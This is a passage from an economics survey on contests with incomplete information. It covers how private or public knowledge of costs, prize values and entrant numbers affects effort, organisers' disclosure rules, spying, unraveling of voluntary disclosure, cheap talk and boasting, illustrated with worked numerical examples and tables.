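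Malueg and Yates (2004) found this indifference in *Rent Seeking with Private Values*, which also allows the two players' types to be correlated. When types are less positively correlated, unequal players meet more often, so effort falls. In the example, a strong player would exert effort of 0.25 if the two players always had the same cost and 0.222 if they never did.

The indifference disappears when one type is more common, as Wasser shows. Here are the results for costs of 1 and 2.

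| Chance of a strong rival | Costs | Effort at cost 1 | Effort at cost 2 | Average effort | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Private | 0.243 | 0.111 | 0.2167 | 0.2611 |
| 80% | Public | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.2183 | 0.2589 |
| 20% | Private | 0.231 | 0.123 | 0.1444 | 0.2575 |
| 20% | Public | 0.228 | 0.122 | 0.1433 | 0.2589 |

When most players are strong, a weak player who doesn't know the rival's strength expects a strong rival and does little. A strong player also expects a strong rival, and so doesn't ease off against a weak one. The strong player wins 69 percent of unequal contests instead of 67, and spending falls. When most players are weak, the strong player expects an easy contest and relaxes too much. The strong player then wins only 65 percent of unequal contests, and both types spend more.

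A ranking that holds in one model may therefore fail in another. Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, finds that contestants prefer public information, while an organiser who wants effort prefers private information. The lower half of the table shows the same pattern. Wasser (2013), in *Incomplete information in rent-seeking contests*, concludes that neither public nor private information always leads to more effort, or to contestants using up a larger share of the prize.

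The effect of information on effort also depends on the number of players and the contest success function. In Wasser's calculations for costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, two players in a lottery contest exert an average effort of 0.2622 each with private information and 0.2616 with public information. With ten players, the averages are 0.1100 and 0.1068. If every player has a head start of 0.1, public information produces more effort than private information once there are five players. In all his two-player lottery examples, the difference is less than 0.002.

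### Not knowing one's own strength

Wasser also considers players who don't even know their own costs and so behave as though everyone had the average cost. For the costs above, each of two players then exerts 0.25, less than in either of the other cases, but together they spend half the prize instead of 48 percent. The gap grows with the number of players. Ten players spend 90 percent of the prize if they know nothing, 78 percent if they know their own costs and 71 percent if they know everyone's. Players who don't know their costs get less effort for what they spend because they can't work harder when their cost is low and hold back when it is high.

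Whether this kind of ignorance lowers effort depends on how strength is modeled. In a 1998 numerical example, Hurley and Shogren found that players who did not know their own types exerted more effort than privately informed ones, the reverse of Wasser's result. Their players differed in how much they valued the prize rather than in their costs.

The earlier pair shows how both can be right. When costs of 1 and 2 are equally likely, players who each know only their own cost exert an average effort of 0.177. Players who don't know their costs act on the average cost of 1.5 and exert less, 0.167. Suppose instead that the marginal cost is 1 and values of 1 and 1/2 are equally likely. Players who know only their own value then exert the same efforts as those who knew only their own cost, but players who don't know their values act on the average value of 0.75 and exert more, 0.1875.

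Comparisons like these would mean little if a contest had several equilibria with different payoffs. Hurley and Shogren showed in 1998 that when one player has two types and the other has three, a contest has at most one equilibrium in which all types exert positive effort. Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, prove uniqueness for a much broader class of contests, those in which extra effort has constant or diminishing impact and the marginal cost of effort doesn't fall. Their result covers independent types, correlated types and prizes of uncertain value, as long as every player can exert some effort.

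### A prize of uncertain value

Contestants may also be unsure what the prize is worth. Sisak's *Heterogeneity in Contests* (2011) gives the example of firms competing for the right to drill for oil in a region. The oil is worth much the same to whoever wins, but nobody knows how much there is, and one firm may have better surveys than another. Economists call this a *common-value* contest. Wärneryd (2003) analysed contests where only one side knows the value.

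Suppose two players, each with a marginal cost of effort of 1, compete in a lottery contest for a prize whose value V is 1 or 3 with equal probability. If neither knows V, each exerts effort equal to a quarter of its average, which is 0.5. If both know V, each exerts effort of V/4, which also averages 0.5.

If only the first player knows the value, the second chooses a single effort y and the first responds with √(V·y) − y. The second player's condition for a best response is then E[√V]/√y − 1 = 1, so

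√y = E[√V]/2.

This gives y = 0.467. The informed player exerts 0.217 for the small prize and 0.717 for the large one, which also averages 0.467.

| Who knows the value | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Average total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| First player only | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.933 |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The uninformed player wins 54 percent of the time, more often than the informed one, but gets the lower payoff because they win 68 percent of the small prizes and only 39 percent of the large ones. Effort is lower than when the players are equally well informed, because one player tries harder than the other whether the prize is small or large.

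Each player gains by openly learning the value, whatever the other does. The first to learn gains 0.100, and the second then gains 0.033, which leaves both back at 0.5. If a survey costs less than 0.033, both players will buy one and end up worse off than if surveys were unavailable.

Public information about the prize's value is worthless to these players because their costs are proportional to effort. *The value of public information in common-value Tullock contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2017) covers the general question. The information can have value under a different cost function. If effort x costs x + x², each player chooses the effort at which x + 2x² equals a quarter of the prize's expected value. If neither player knows the value, each spends 0.405. If both know it, each spends 0.217 on the small prize and 0.581 on the large one, an average of 0.399. The saving is about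 1 percent of each player's payoff.

These calculations assume that the uninformed player takes into account that they will win mostly when the prize is small. People often don't seem to do this. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports an experiment with all-pay auctions, some of which had a common-value component. In those auctions, subjects often spent more than the prize's expected value given a win, so they could expect to lose money even when they won.

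### Paying to spy

Contestants rarely have complete information about their rivals, and they may not know how much a rival's spy has found out about them. *Spying in Contests* (Chen, 2017) mentions that people working for Procter & Gamble searched the rubbish of Unilever, its competitor in hair care. A firm in Unilever's position may know that somebody searched its rubbish but not what they found.

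In 1995, Baik and Shogren wrote the pioneering paper on spying in contests. Chen objects that the two players in their model could each believe, even in equilibrium, that they had a 60 percent chance of winning. His own model requires the players' beliefs to be consistent. In it, two players compete in an all-pay auction, and each values the prize at either a high or a low amount. Before choosing effort, each receives a private signal about the other's value. A player can buy a more accurate signal at a higher cost.

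In Chen's example, each player's value is 2 or 1 with equal probability. Without spying, each player expects a payoff of 0.25. A low-value player exerts at most 0.5 and a high-value player between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose one player could learn the other's value without the other suspecting. A high-value spy would exert just over 0.5 against a low-value rival and win for certain, for a payoff of 1.5. Against a high-value rival, the spy could still get 0.5. A low-value spy would get 0.5 against a low-value rival and exert no effort against a high-value one. Averaged over these cases, the spy expects 0.625, two and a half times the payoff without spying.

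If both players learn each other's values and both know it, the gain disappears and each player's expected payoff returns to 0.25. A high-value player earns 1 on average against a low-value rival, and nobody earns anything on average in the other pairings. Average effort falls from 0.625 to 0.5625 each, but the low-value player now wins a quarter of the contests between unequal players. The prize then goes to the player who values it less, and this loss cancels the saving in effort.

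Between these extremes, both players do better. Suppose each player's signal changes their estimate of the probability that the rival has a high value from 1/2 to somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. By Chen's formulas, each player's expected payoff is 0.310 and their average effort is 0.565. When the signal suggests a high-value rival, a high-value player works harder and a low-value player gives up more readily. High-value players still always beat low-value ones, so the players gain all the effort they save.

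Chen finds that the target of spying benefits as well as the spy. Targets know their own value, so they can guess what the spy has seen and how the spy will react. This advantage fades as signals become very accurate. A low-value player who expects to be found out must vary their effort to avoid being narrowly beaten, and at high accuracy the efforts of low-value and high-value players begin to overlap. Knowing a rival's type is then less useful for predicting their effort, and the marginal value of accuracy is zero when signals are perfect.

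Chen's players choose imperfect signals of a rival's strength when the first bit of accuracy costs almost nothing and the cost then rises steeply enough. Even after paying for these signals, they are at least as well off as they would be with no spying or with free, perfect signals.

*Know thy enemy* (2025), a later study of the same question, confirms that partial information benefits both players and that a player loses nothing by being the target of a rival's information gathering. It also finds that the player with the more accurate signal wins more often for the same average effort. But if players can't observe how accurate each other's signals are, both may choose to learn nothing.

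## Whether an organiser should reveal the contestants' strength

An employer running a promotion contest often knows more about the candidates than they know about each other. It can publish their past results before the contest or keep them private. Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, asks which is better for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. The organiser commits to a disclosure rule before learning how strong the contestants are, and whatever it reveals is true.

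### Two contestants of two possible types

Suppose two contestants compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 1. Each is strong (marginal cost 1/2) with probability q and otherwise weak (marginal cost 1), and each knows only their own type. If the organiser reveals both types, total effort is 1.0 when both contestants are strong, 0.667 when there is one of each type and 0.5 when both are weak.

Concealment lowers effort in even contests and raises it in uneven ones. When q is one half and contestants don't know each other's types, total effort is 0.944 for two strong contestants, 0.472 for two weak ones and 0.708 for an uneven pair. Half of all pairs are uneven, so the gains and losses in effort cancel and the organiser is indifferent, as Malueg and Yates found.

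For other values of q, it helps to recall that each type's spending equals the average closeness, p(1 − p), of the contests it might be in, and that closeness is 1/4 in an even contest. If k is the closeness of an uneven contest, average spending is

q/4 + (1 − q)·k for a strong contestant and

(1 − q)/4 + q·k for a weak one.

These formulas hold whether the types are public or private. The organiser's rule therefore affects total effort only through k, and the organiser wants uneven contests to be as close as possible.

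When types are public, both sides of an uneven contest exert the same effort. When types are private, the strong side's effort exceeds the weak side's by (2q − 1)(1/4 − k). If strong types are more common than weak ones, this difference is positive, so concealment makes uneven contests more lopsided and disclosure produces more effort. If weak types are more common, the difference is negative and concealment produces more effort. Wasser's calculations showed this pattern, and Serena proves it for any two costs and any r up to 1.

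### Revealing the types only when both are strong

An organiser can do better than either policy by letting the announcement depend on the pair. Serena finds that the best rule of this kind is to reveal the types only if both contestants are strong. A strong contestant who hears nothing can then infer that the rival is weak, and so eases off. A weak contestant still doesn't know the rival's strength, and so works harder than against a rival known to be strong. Both reactions make uneven contests closer, whatever the value of q.

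The table gives expected total effort for marginal costs of 1/2 and 1.

| Chance that a contestant is strong | Always reveal | Never reveal | Reveal only if both strong | Reveal only if both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| 80% | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.863 |

Revealing the contestants' types only when both are weak produces the least effort, so a government that regards lobbying as waste should prefer this rule.

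The differences are small here. At even odds, the best rule raises effort by only 0.8 percent compared with always revealing. The differences grow with the gap between the types. If the weak type's marginal cost is ten times the strong type's, the gain at even odds is about 10 percent.

The best rule also requires the organiser to commit to it before seeing the contestants' types. At even odds, two weak contestants who hear nothing exert a total effort of 0.476, but they would exert 0.5 if the organiser told them they were equal. An organiser that could decide after seeing the types would therefore always reveal an even match. Contestants would then take silence to mean an uneven match, and the outcome would be the same as under full disclosure. An organiser that runs the same contest repeatedly has a reputation to protect, which makes its commitment more believable.

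### When only one contestant's strength is unknown

An established firm's strength is often public while a newcomer's is not. Zhang and Zhou study this case in *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014) and allow the organiser to reveal the newcomer's strength imperfectly. They use *Bayesian persuasion*, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The organiser commits to a rule that sets the probability of each message according to the newcomer's strength. A message can raise or lower the established firm's estimate of the chance that the newcomer is strong, but the average of these estimates, weighted by the probability of each message, must equal the original estimate.

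The organiser should reveal everything if the curve relating total effort to the incumbent's belief about the newcomer's type bends upwards, because spreading the beliefs out then raises average effort. If the curve bends downwards, the organiser should reveal nothing. Zhang and Zhou show that with two types the curve bends the same way throughout, so partial disclosure can't beat both full disclosure and concealment. Full disclosure is best if the incumbent is stronger than the geometric mean of the newcomer's two types, and concealment is best if the incumbent is weaker. The odds of facing each type don't affect which policy is best.

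In the earlier example, the newcomer's marginal cost was 1 or 2 with equal probability. Disclosing it raises total effort from 0.3816 to 0.3835 if the incumbent's cost is 1.2, but lowers total effort from 0.3220 to 0.3203 if the incumbent's cost is 1.7. Denter and Sisak found that the players' own preferences switch at the same dividing line but in the opposite direction, so the organiser wants the newcomer's type to be public when both players would prefer the incumbent not to know it.

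With three or more types, partial disclosure can be best. In Zhang and Zhou's example, the incumbent values the prize at 2.5 and the newcomer values it at 1, 4 or 9 with equal probability. The best rule uses two messages. The organiser always sends the first if the newcomer's value is 1 and the second if it is 4. If the value is 9, the organiser sends the first message 67 percent of the time and the second 33 percent. Total effort is 1.447, compared with 1.432 under concealment and 1.403 under full disclosure. The rule separates the values of 1 and 4, whose geometric mean of 2 is below the incumbent's value, and pools the discouraging value of 9 with each of them.

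### Disclosure combined with favouritism

An organiser may also be able to handicap one side. *Competitive balance* (Clark and Kundu, 2021) models a contest in which a newcomer's skill multiplies their effort by either x or 1/x, where x is below 1, and only the newcomer knows which. The organiser sets a further weight on the newcomer's effort before the skill is revealed, and also chooses how much to disclose about that skill. For example, a firm might test outside applicants, decide whether to publish the results, and give its own staff better or worse support.

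If the organiser favours neither side, disclosure does not affect total effort. If a fixed weight favours one side, full, partial or no disclosure may be best. But Clark and Kundu prove that an organiser who can choose the weight freely never wants partial disclosure. If the newcomer is probably weak, the best policy is to favour the newcomer and conceal their skill. If the newcomer is probably strong, the best policy is usually to favour the incumbent and disclose the newcomer's skill.

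Suppose the newcomer's multiplier is 1/2 (weak) or 2 (strong), and the newcomer has an 80 percent chance of being weak. Without favouritism, total effort is 0.444. Weighting the newcomer's effort by 1.7 raises the total to 0.476 if the organiser conceals the newcomer's skill, while disclosure gives at most 0.468. Disclosure does worse because it would sometimes reveal that the favoured newcomer is also strong, and the incumbent would then largely give up. If the newcomer instead has an 80 percent chance of being strong, disclosure with a weight of about 0.61 gives 0.468, while concealment gives at most 0.45. This weight protects the incumbent against a strong newcomer, so learning that the newcomer is strong encourages the incumbent to compete.

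An organiser can also combine favouritism and information when the value of the prize is unknown. *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies an all-pay auction whose organiser receives a signal of that value and can pass it to both players, one or neither. If the organiser gives both players the same information, the usual levelling weight still maximises total effort. But an organiser that uses only the winning design may prefer to inform one player and favour the other.

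Suppose two players with a marginal cost of 1 compete for a prize worth 1 or 20 with equal probability. If neither knows the value and the organiser treats them equally, total effort averages 10.5 and the winner's effort averages 7. If the organiser instead tells only the first player the value and doubles the second player's score, the first player gives up when the prize is small but exerts effort of up to 20 when it is large, more than they would ever exert without knowing the value. Average total effort falls to 10, but the winner's average effort rises to 7.5. Deng and colleagues find that when the players' costs differ and this arrangement is best, the organiser should inform the underdog.

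### Private and public messages in an all-pay auction

Concealment looks stronger in contests without noise. In *Information Disclosure in Contests*, Chen (2019) reports that Lu, Ma and Wang found in 2018 that, in an all-pay auction where each player values the prize at a high or low amount, never revealing the values produces more effort than any rule of the kind Serena considers. In the spying example, where values of 2 and 1 were equally likely, total effort was 1.25 when the values were concealed and 1.125 when they were fully disclosed.

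Chen also lets the organiser send imperfect messages. If the organiser privately gives each player a hint about the other's value, total effort falls no matter how accurate the hint is.

A public message can do the reverse. In Chen's example, with the same values of 2 and 1, the organiser announces a close match whenever the two values are equal, and half the time when they differ. Otherwise it announces a mismatch. After hearing of a close match, each player thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the rival's value equals their own. They compete so hard that both have an expected payoff of zero, yet the player with the higher value always wins when the values differ. Total effort after this announcement averages 5/3, which is the prize's average value to the winner.

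The organiser announces a close match three quarters of the time. After a mismatch, total effort is only 0.75. The overall average is

¾ × 5/3 + ¼ × 0.75 = 1.4375,

or 15 percent more than under concealment. Both players know that the other has heard the same announcement, so it can intensify competition on both sides at once. A private hint can't do this, because neither player knows what the other has heard. Lu, Ma and Wang's rules either identify a pair for certain or say nothing about it, so they don't include Chen's partly random announcement.

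### When a leader's effort helps the other side

In every Tullock contest, extra effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros call this *suppression*. When the leader's extra effort instead makes the trailing side's effort more effective, they call it *empowerment*. In a patent race with strong legal protection, more research by the leading firm may close off opportunities for its rival. If protection is weak, the rival can learn from that research by imitation or by hiring the leader's staff, which makes its own research more productive.

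Their model allows for both. In a simple version, a player who exerts x against y wins with probability

1/2 + (x − y)(1 − x − y + a·x·y),

as long as this is between 0 and 1. A positive a gives suppression and a negative a gives empowerment. If the player doesn't know y, the average gain from another unit of effort is

1 − 2x + 2a·x·E[y] − a·E[y²].

Uncertainty about costs makes the rival's effort more variable, which raises E[y²] for a given average effort. The last term then lowers the gain from effort under suppression, so both players exert less effort, and raises it under empowerment, so both exert more.

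The best disclosure rule therefore changes with the sign of a. Disclosure here, unlike in Serena's model, means choosing how much each player privately learns about *their own* cost, for example by giving contestants the results of a trial. Suppose each player's cost is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75.

| Type of interaction | Average effort if players don't know their own costs | Average effort if they do |
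|---|---|---|
| Suppression (a = 1) | 0.293 | 0.272 |
| No interaction (a = 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Empowerment (a = −1) | 0.225 | 0.229 |

Sorokin and Matros prove that no intermediate signal is better than revealing everything or nothing, because total effort depends on the signal only through the variance of the players' estimates of their own costs. An organiser under suppression wants that variance to be zero, while one under empowerment wants it to be as large as possible. The proof assumes that every type exerts some effort and that the formula's limits at 0 and 1 don't affect anyone's choice.

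Sorokin and Matros argue that the familiar discouraging effect of uncertainty comes from suppression and is not a general property of contests. Their own rule isn't general either. A lottery contest is suppressive, yet in the earlier example with costs of 1 and 2, players exerted more effort on average when they knew their own costs. In that contest, a low cost raises effort by more than a high cost lowers it, and this outweighs the effect of suppression. In Sorokin and Matros's model, effort is linear in cost, so knowing one's cost doesn't raise average effort in this way. To apply their rule, an organiser needs to know how effort responds to cost as well as whether leaders help or hinder their rivals.

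### Revealing how many have entered

Contestants may also not know how many rivals they have. Lim and Matros showed in 2009 that for identical players in a lottery contest, revealing the number of entrants, n, doesn't change expected total effort. Concealing n doesn't affect how close the contest is, because each entrant wins with probability 1/n either way. An entrant who doesn't know n exerts the average of the efforts they would choose at each possible n, so concealment doesn't change average effort.

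Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, tested this with 216 students at Florida State University. Groups of six played 41 rounds. In each round, students could take a fixed payment for staying out or enter a lottery contest for 120 points. A student who entered alone won the 120 points. The payment was 6 points in some sessions and 48 in others, and entrants either learned how many others had entered or did not. The table shows average investment per entrant in rounds 26 to 40.

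| Payment for staying out | Number revealed | Number concealed | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.9 |
| 48 | 45.7 | 28.9 | 20.5 |

With the low payment, the difference between the two policies was not statistically significant. With the high payment, disclosure raised investment by more than half (p = 0.003), even though an entrant who learned that nobody else had entered could win without investing anything. The effect remained when the average included students who stayed out.

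When the payment for staying out was high, only about 37 percent of students entered, so an entrant who didn't know how many others had entered had good reason to hold back, because they might be alone. Those who learned that they had one or two rivals invested far more than the equilibrium amount. Boosey and colleagues can explain this by assuming that people enjoy winning and also regret giving up the payment when they lose. An organiser who wants effort from a small field may therefore gain by publishing the number of entrants, even though the standard theory predicts no effect.

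The theoretical result is also specific to the lottery contest. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, study all-pay auctions in which potential entrants know their own value for the prize. When individuals compete, revealing the number of entrants and their values always lowers expected total effort. When groups compete and only the best effort in each group counts, revealing this information within each group raises the expected sum of the groups' best efforts, because members then know who should do the work and fewer of them wait for someone else to do it. Revealing it to everyone can raise or lower that sum.

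### If the ablest contestant should win

An organiser choosing a chief executive may care less about effort during the contest than about who wins it. In Serena's model, the disclosure rule matters to such an organiser only when one contestant is strong and the other weak, and the strong one wins more often when these contests are less close. The organiser should therefore reveal the types if strong contestants are rare and conceal them if they are common, which is the reverse of what it should do to increase effort.

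Suppose the marginal cost of effort is 1/2 for a strong contestant and 1 for a weak one, and each contestant has an 80 percent chance of being strong. When a strong contestant faces a weak one, the strong one wins 66.7 percent of the time if the organiser always reveals their types and 68.6 percent if it never does. The figure is 69.6 percent if the organiser reveals the types only when both are weak, which is the worst rule for effort, and 66.2 percent if it reveals them only when both are strong.

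In an all-pay auction, an organiser choosing between concealment and full disclosure doesn't face the same trade-off between effort and selection. In the example with values of 2 and 1, concealment produces more effort than full disclosure and the player with the higher value always wins, whereas under full disclosure that player loses a quarter of uneven contests. Chen's public message produces even more effort than concealment, but the player with the lower value then wins an eighth of uneven contests.

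## Revealing one's own strength by proof or by talk

Contestants can also reveal their strength themselves, without an organiser or a costly display of ability. A firm can show a rival audited accounts, which the rival can check and so has reason to believe. Two firms can agree to exchange cost data before either knows what its own data will show, and each has reason to believe the other's data if the agreement is binding. A chief executive can simply announce that the company is going to win, but the announcement is believable only if there is a penalty for being wrong.

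### How disclosure unravels

Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, study noisy contests between players who know their own types and can prove them before the contest or stay silent. Their main result is that if one side is the favourite whatever the two types are, the only equilibrium outcome is that both types become known.

Suppose everyone knows that the favourite's marginal cost is 1. The underdog's is 1.5, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and only the underdog knows which. The table gives the underdog's expected payoff in a lottery contest for a prize of 1.

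| Underdog's cost | Silent, if no type reveals | Silent, if only cost 3 reveals | Reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.191 | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.063 |

If no type reveals anything, the favourite exerts effort of 0.212. An underdog with a cost of 3 can lower this to 0.188 by proving how weak they are, so they do. The other two types would be worse off if they revealed their costs. But a favourite who expects the weakest type to reveal will conclude that a silent underdog has a cost of 1.5 or 2, and will exert 0.230. An underdog with a cost of 2 now does better by revealing too. The favourite can then infer that an underdog who stays silent is the strongest type. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

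The argument works for any number of types. A favourite with cost c_F who faces a silent underdog is in the same position as the uninformed incumbent discussed earlier, so √x_F = E[√c]/(c_F + E[c]), where c is the underdog's cost. This is a weighted average of √c/(c_F + c), the value √x_F would take if the favourite knew c, with weights proportional to c_F + c. So unless the favourite would exert the same effort against every silent type, at least one of them would face less effort by revealing its cost.

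This argument holds whoever the favourite is, and Ewerhart and Lareida find that disclosure always unravels when only one side has private information. The newcomer in the earlier example, whose cost is 1 or 2, would reveal weakness to an incumbent with a cost of 1.2 but strength to one with a cost of 1.7, because each disclosure leads the incumbent to exert less effort.

A favourite with private information reveals strength because the underdog exerts less effort when expecting more from the favourite. If the underdog's cost is 1.5 and the favourite's is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, the underdog exerts effort of 0.144 against a favourite who reveals nothing. A favourite who proves that their cost is 0.5 lowers the underdog's effort to 0.125 and raises their own payoff from 0.535 to 0.563.

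When both sides have private information, the unraveling starts with the weakest underdog and the strongest favourite. In an earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary disclosure in unfair contests* (Ewerhart and Grünseis, 2018), disclosure then sometimes provokes "dominant" or "defiant" behaviour instead of the reaction the player wanted. The type at the edge of the silent group still gains from disclosing on average. Ewerhart and Lareida report that the result also holds if the two players' types are correlated, if evidence only narrows down the possible types, or if the players disclose in turn.

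Unraveling can leave both players worse off on average than if neither could prove anything. In the example with three types, the underdog's expected payoff averaged over types falls from 0.118 to 0.111, and the favourite's falls from 0.459 to 0.456. Before learning their own cost, the underdog would therefore like to promise to stay silent. If they can make that promise binding, disclosure no longer unravels.

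### Where disclosure stops short

Unraveling can also fail if the players may be too similar in strength. Suppose each player in a lottery contest has a cost of 1 or 2 with equal probability. If everyone reveals, a strong player expects a payoff of 0.3472. If rivals read silence as weakness, a strong player does slightly better by hiding (0.3487), because the gain from a strong rival's lower effort exceeds the loss from a weak rival's higher effort. If rivals read silence as strength, a weak player does better by hiding (0.1826 instead of 0.1806). No reading of silence makes both types willing to reveal. Silence by everyone isn't an equilibrium either, because a strong player could then raise their payoff from 0.3472 to 0.3497 by revealing.

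Proof may also cost something, such as an auditor's fee. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies managers who disclose information to investors, and shows that full disclosure is still an equilibrium if every manager who pays the cost ends up at least as well off as the worst possible news would leave them. But there may also be equilibria with only partial disclosure.

Both kinds of equilibrium can occur in the three-type contest when proof costs 0.01. In one, the underdogs with costs of 2 and 3 both pay for proof, so the favourite can infer that a silent underdog has a cost of 1.5. In the other, only the underdog with a cost of 3 pays. The favourite then exerts less effort against a silent underdog, and the type with a cost of 2 would gain only 0.008 from proof, which is less than proof costs.

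People may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, notes that receivers in earlier market experiments were not suspicious enough of people who withheld information, so disclosure stayed incomplete. In a contest, an underdog's silence should suggest strength. If the favourite in the example ignored silence and still exerted an effort of 0.212, underdogs with costs of 1.5 and 2 would have no reason to reveal them.

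### Why rivals ignore bare claims

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Suppose the favourite believed an underdog who claimed a cost of 3, and so exerted effort of 0.188. An underdog whose cost was really 1.5 would have an expected payoff of 0.221 after making that claim, compared with 0.160 after telling the truth. Every type of underdog does better when the favourite tries less, so every type would make the claim that most reduced the favourite's effort. The favourite learns nothing from a claim that every type would make, and ignores it. The underdog ignores a favourite's claim to be strong for the same reason.

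Ewerhart and Lareida find that a trustworthy mediator doesn't help. The mediator could listen to each side in private and pass on only part of what they heard, but couldn't check whether it was true.

A 2009 experiment by Sutter and Strassmair, in which communication between rival teams lowered effort, may seem to contradict this. Fu, Gürtler and Münster (2013), in *Communication and commitment in contests*, cite it as indirect evidence that messages can discourage a rival. But communication also lets rivals agree to exert less effort, which has nothing to do with revealing strength.

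### Agreements made before types are known

Promising in advance to share information differs from revealing it later, because the promise covers good and bad news alike. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) studies such promises in an all-pay auction between two firms. In its main model, each firm makes a binding decision about whether to share before it learns how much it values the prize.

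Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. The table gives a firm's expected profit.

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps its value secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Firm keeps its value secret | 0.227 | 0.167 |

A firm does better to keep its value secret, whether or not its rival reveals its own. Once a firm's value is public, its rival knows the most the firm could sensibly spend. A firm with the highest possible value, 1, expects a payoff of 0.5 if neither firm shares, but only 0.368 if it alone has revealed its value. Kovenock and colleagues prove that secrecy is better for any continuous distribution of values, as long as both firms' values are drawn from it.

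If the firms can only share information jointly, for example through an industry association, each firm's expected payoff is 0.167 with or without the agreement. The agreement lowers each firm's average effort from 0.167 to 0.139, but it also lets the firm that values the prize less sometimes win, and this loss cancels the saving. A government that wants research effort should therefore ban such agreements. Unequal firms may have stronger preferences about them. If one firm's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and h, where h is more than 1, the second firm always wants the agreement, but the first wants it only if h is greater than 2.

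The advice to governments changes if the prize is worth the same to both firms and each knows only part of that value. Suppose the value is the sum of two numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each firm knows one of them. If both firms keep their numbers secret, each earns 0.167 on average and total effort averages 0.667. If both share, competition raises average total effort to 1, which equals the prize's average value, and profits fall to zero. The firms would never agree to share, but a government that valued their effort highly enough could require it.

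Kovenock and colleagues also let firms decide whether to disclose their values after learning them, as in Ewerhart and Lareida's model. The all-pay auction then has an equilibrium in which no firm reveals anything and another with full disclosure. In the second, a firm that stays silent faces a rival who assumes their values are equal and competes so hard that the silent firm gains nothing. Ewerhart and Grünseis describe their result as the opposite of the one for the all-pay auction. Noise may not fully explain the difference, because the two firms in the all-pay auction also start out as equals. Full disclosure can fail between equals even when there is noise, as in the lottery contest between players with costs of 1 or 2.

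Two other studies of all-pay auctions also find that players do not fully share their information. In *Information Sharing Decisions in All-pay Auctions with Correlated Types*, Lu, Ma and Wang (2023) let each player choose the probability of sharing. Players share nothing if their types are negatively correlated and share partially if they are positively correlated. In a variant of his spying model, Chen lets players commit, at no cost, to send the rival a signal of their own value. No equilibrium has full disclosure.

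Wu and Zheng (2017), in *Information sharing in private value lottery contest*, study this question in contests with noise. The answer can depend greatly on the odds. Suppose, for example, that each player will have a cost of 1 (strong) or 2 (weak) and decides beforehand whether to share it.

| Chance of being strong | Rival's choice | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
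| 20% | Shares | 0.2589 | 0.2586 |
| 20% | Secrecy | 0.2582 | 0.2575 |
| 50% | Shares | 0.2639 | 0.2649 |
| 50% | Secrecy | 0.2641 | 0.2639 |
| 80% | Shares | 0.2589 | 0.2607 |
| 80% | Secrecy | 0.2601 | 0.2611 |

Whatever the rival does, a player does better to reveal their strength when strong players are rare and to keep it secret when they are common. When strong and weak players are equally likely, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so exactly one of them reveals. In every case the choice changes a player's payoff by less than 1 percent, whereas in the all-pay auction a player who reveals alone loses a third of their profit.

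### A boast that costs the loser

Before Germany's 2002 election, Guido Westerwelle of the Free Democratic Party publicly set a target of 18 percent of the vote. The party got 7.4 percent, and the press ridiculed him. Fu and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call a *message of confidence*, a public prediction of victory that hurts the sender only if they lose.

The message makes the sender try harder. If the prize is worth v and losing after a boast carries a penalty of k, the sender is better off by v + k from winning rather than losing, and so competes as if the prize were worth v + k. When a favourite does this, the underdog eases off.

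Suppose the prize of a lottery contest is worth 600 to the favourite and 400 to the underdog, and k is 100. Without a message, the players exert efforts of 144 and 96, and the favourite's expected payoff is 216. If the favourite boasts, the efforts become 162 and 93. The favourite's chance of winning rises from 60 to 64 percent, but its expected payoff falls to 183. Boasting would lower that payoff by 38 if the underdog didn't react, and the underdog's lower effort restores only 6. An underdog who boasts loses more. The favourite responds with more effort, and the underdog's expected payoff falls from 64 to 3.

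This holds for any values. If the sender wins with probability p, raising k by one unit adds 1 − p to the expected penalty. The rival's response is worth

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

to the sender. This is negative for an underdog. For a favourite it is positive but always less than 1 − p, so the boast never pays for itself. At p = 0.6 the favourite recovers only 12 percent of the cost. The small commitments in Dixit's analysis, by contrast, have almost no direct cost.

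Fu and colleagues find that players don't gain from boasting in an all-pay auction either. To find an exception, they had to construct a contest with draws in which player 2's chance of winning collapses once player 1's effort rises slightly above its usual level.

### When boasting pays

A boast can help the favourite if entering the contest has a cost, because it can keep the rival out. In the example with values of 600 and 400, suppose each player must pay 60 to enter. Without messages, the underdog expects 64 from competing, before the fee, so both players enter and the favourite is left with 156 after the fee. If the favourite boasts, the underdog would expect only 53 before the fee, so it stays out. The favourite then wins without effort and keeps 540, and the boast costs it nothing because it can't lose without a rival.

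If entry costs between 238 and 400, there is also an equilibrium in which the underdog boasts and the favourite stays out, so the prize goes to the player who values it less. When the players' values are close, each may boast with some probability, so sometimes both boast and then have to compete. Keeping a rival out reduces wasted effort in lobbying, but it removes useful competition from a research race.

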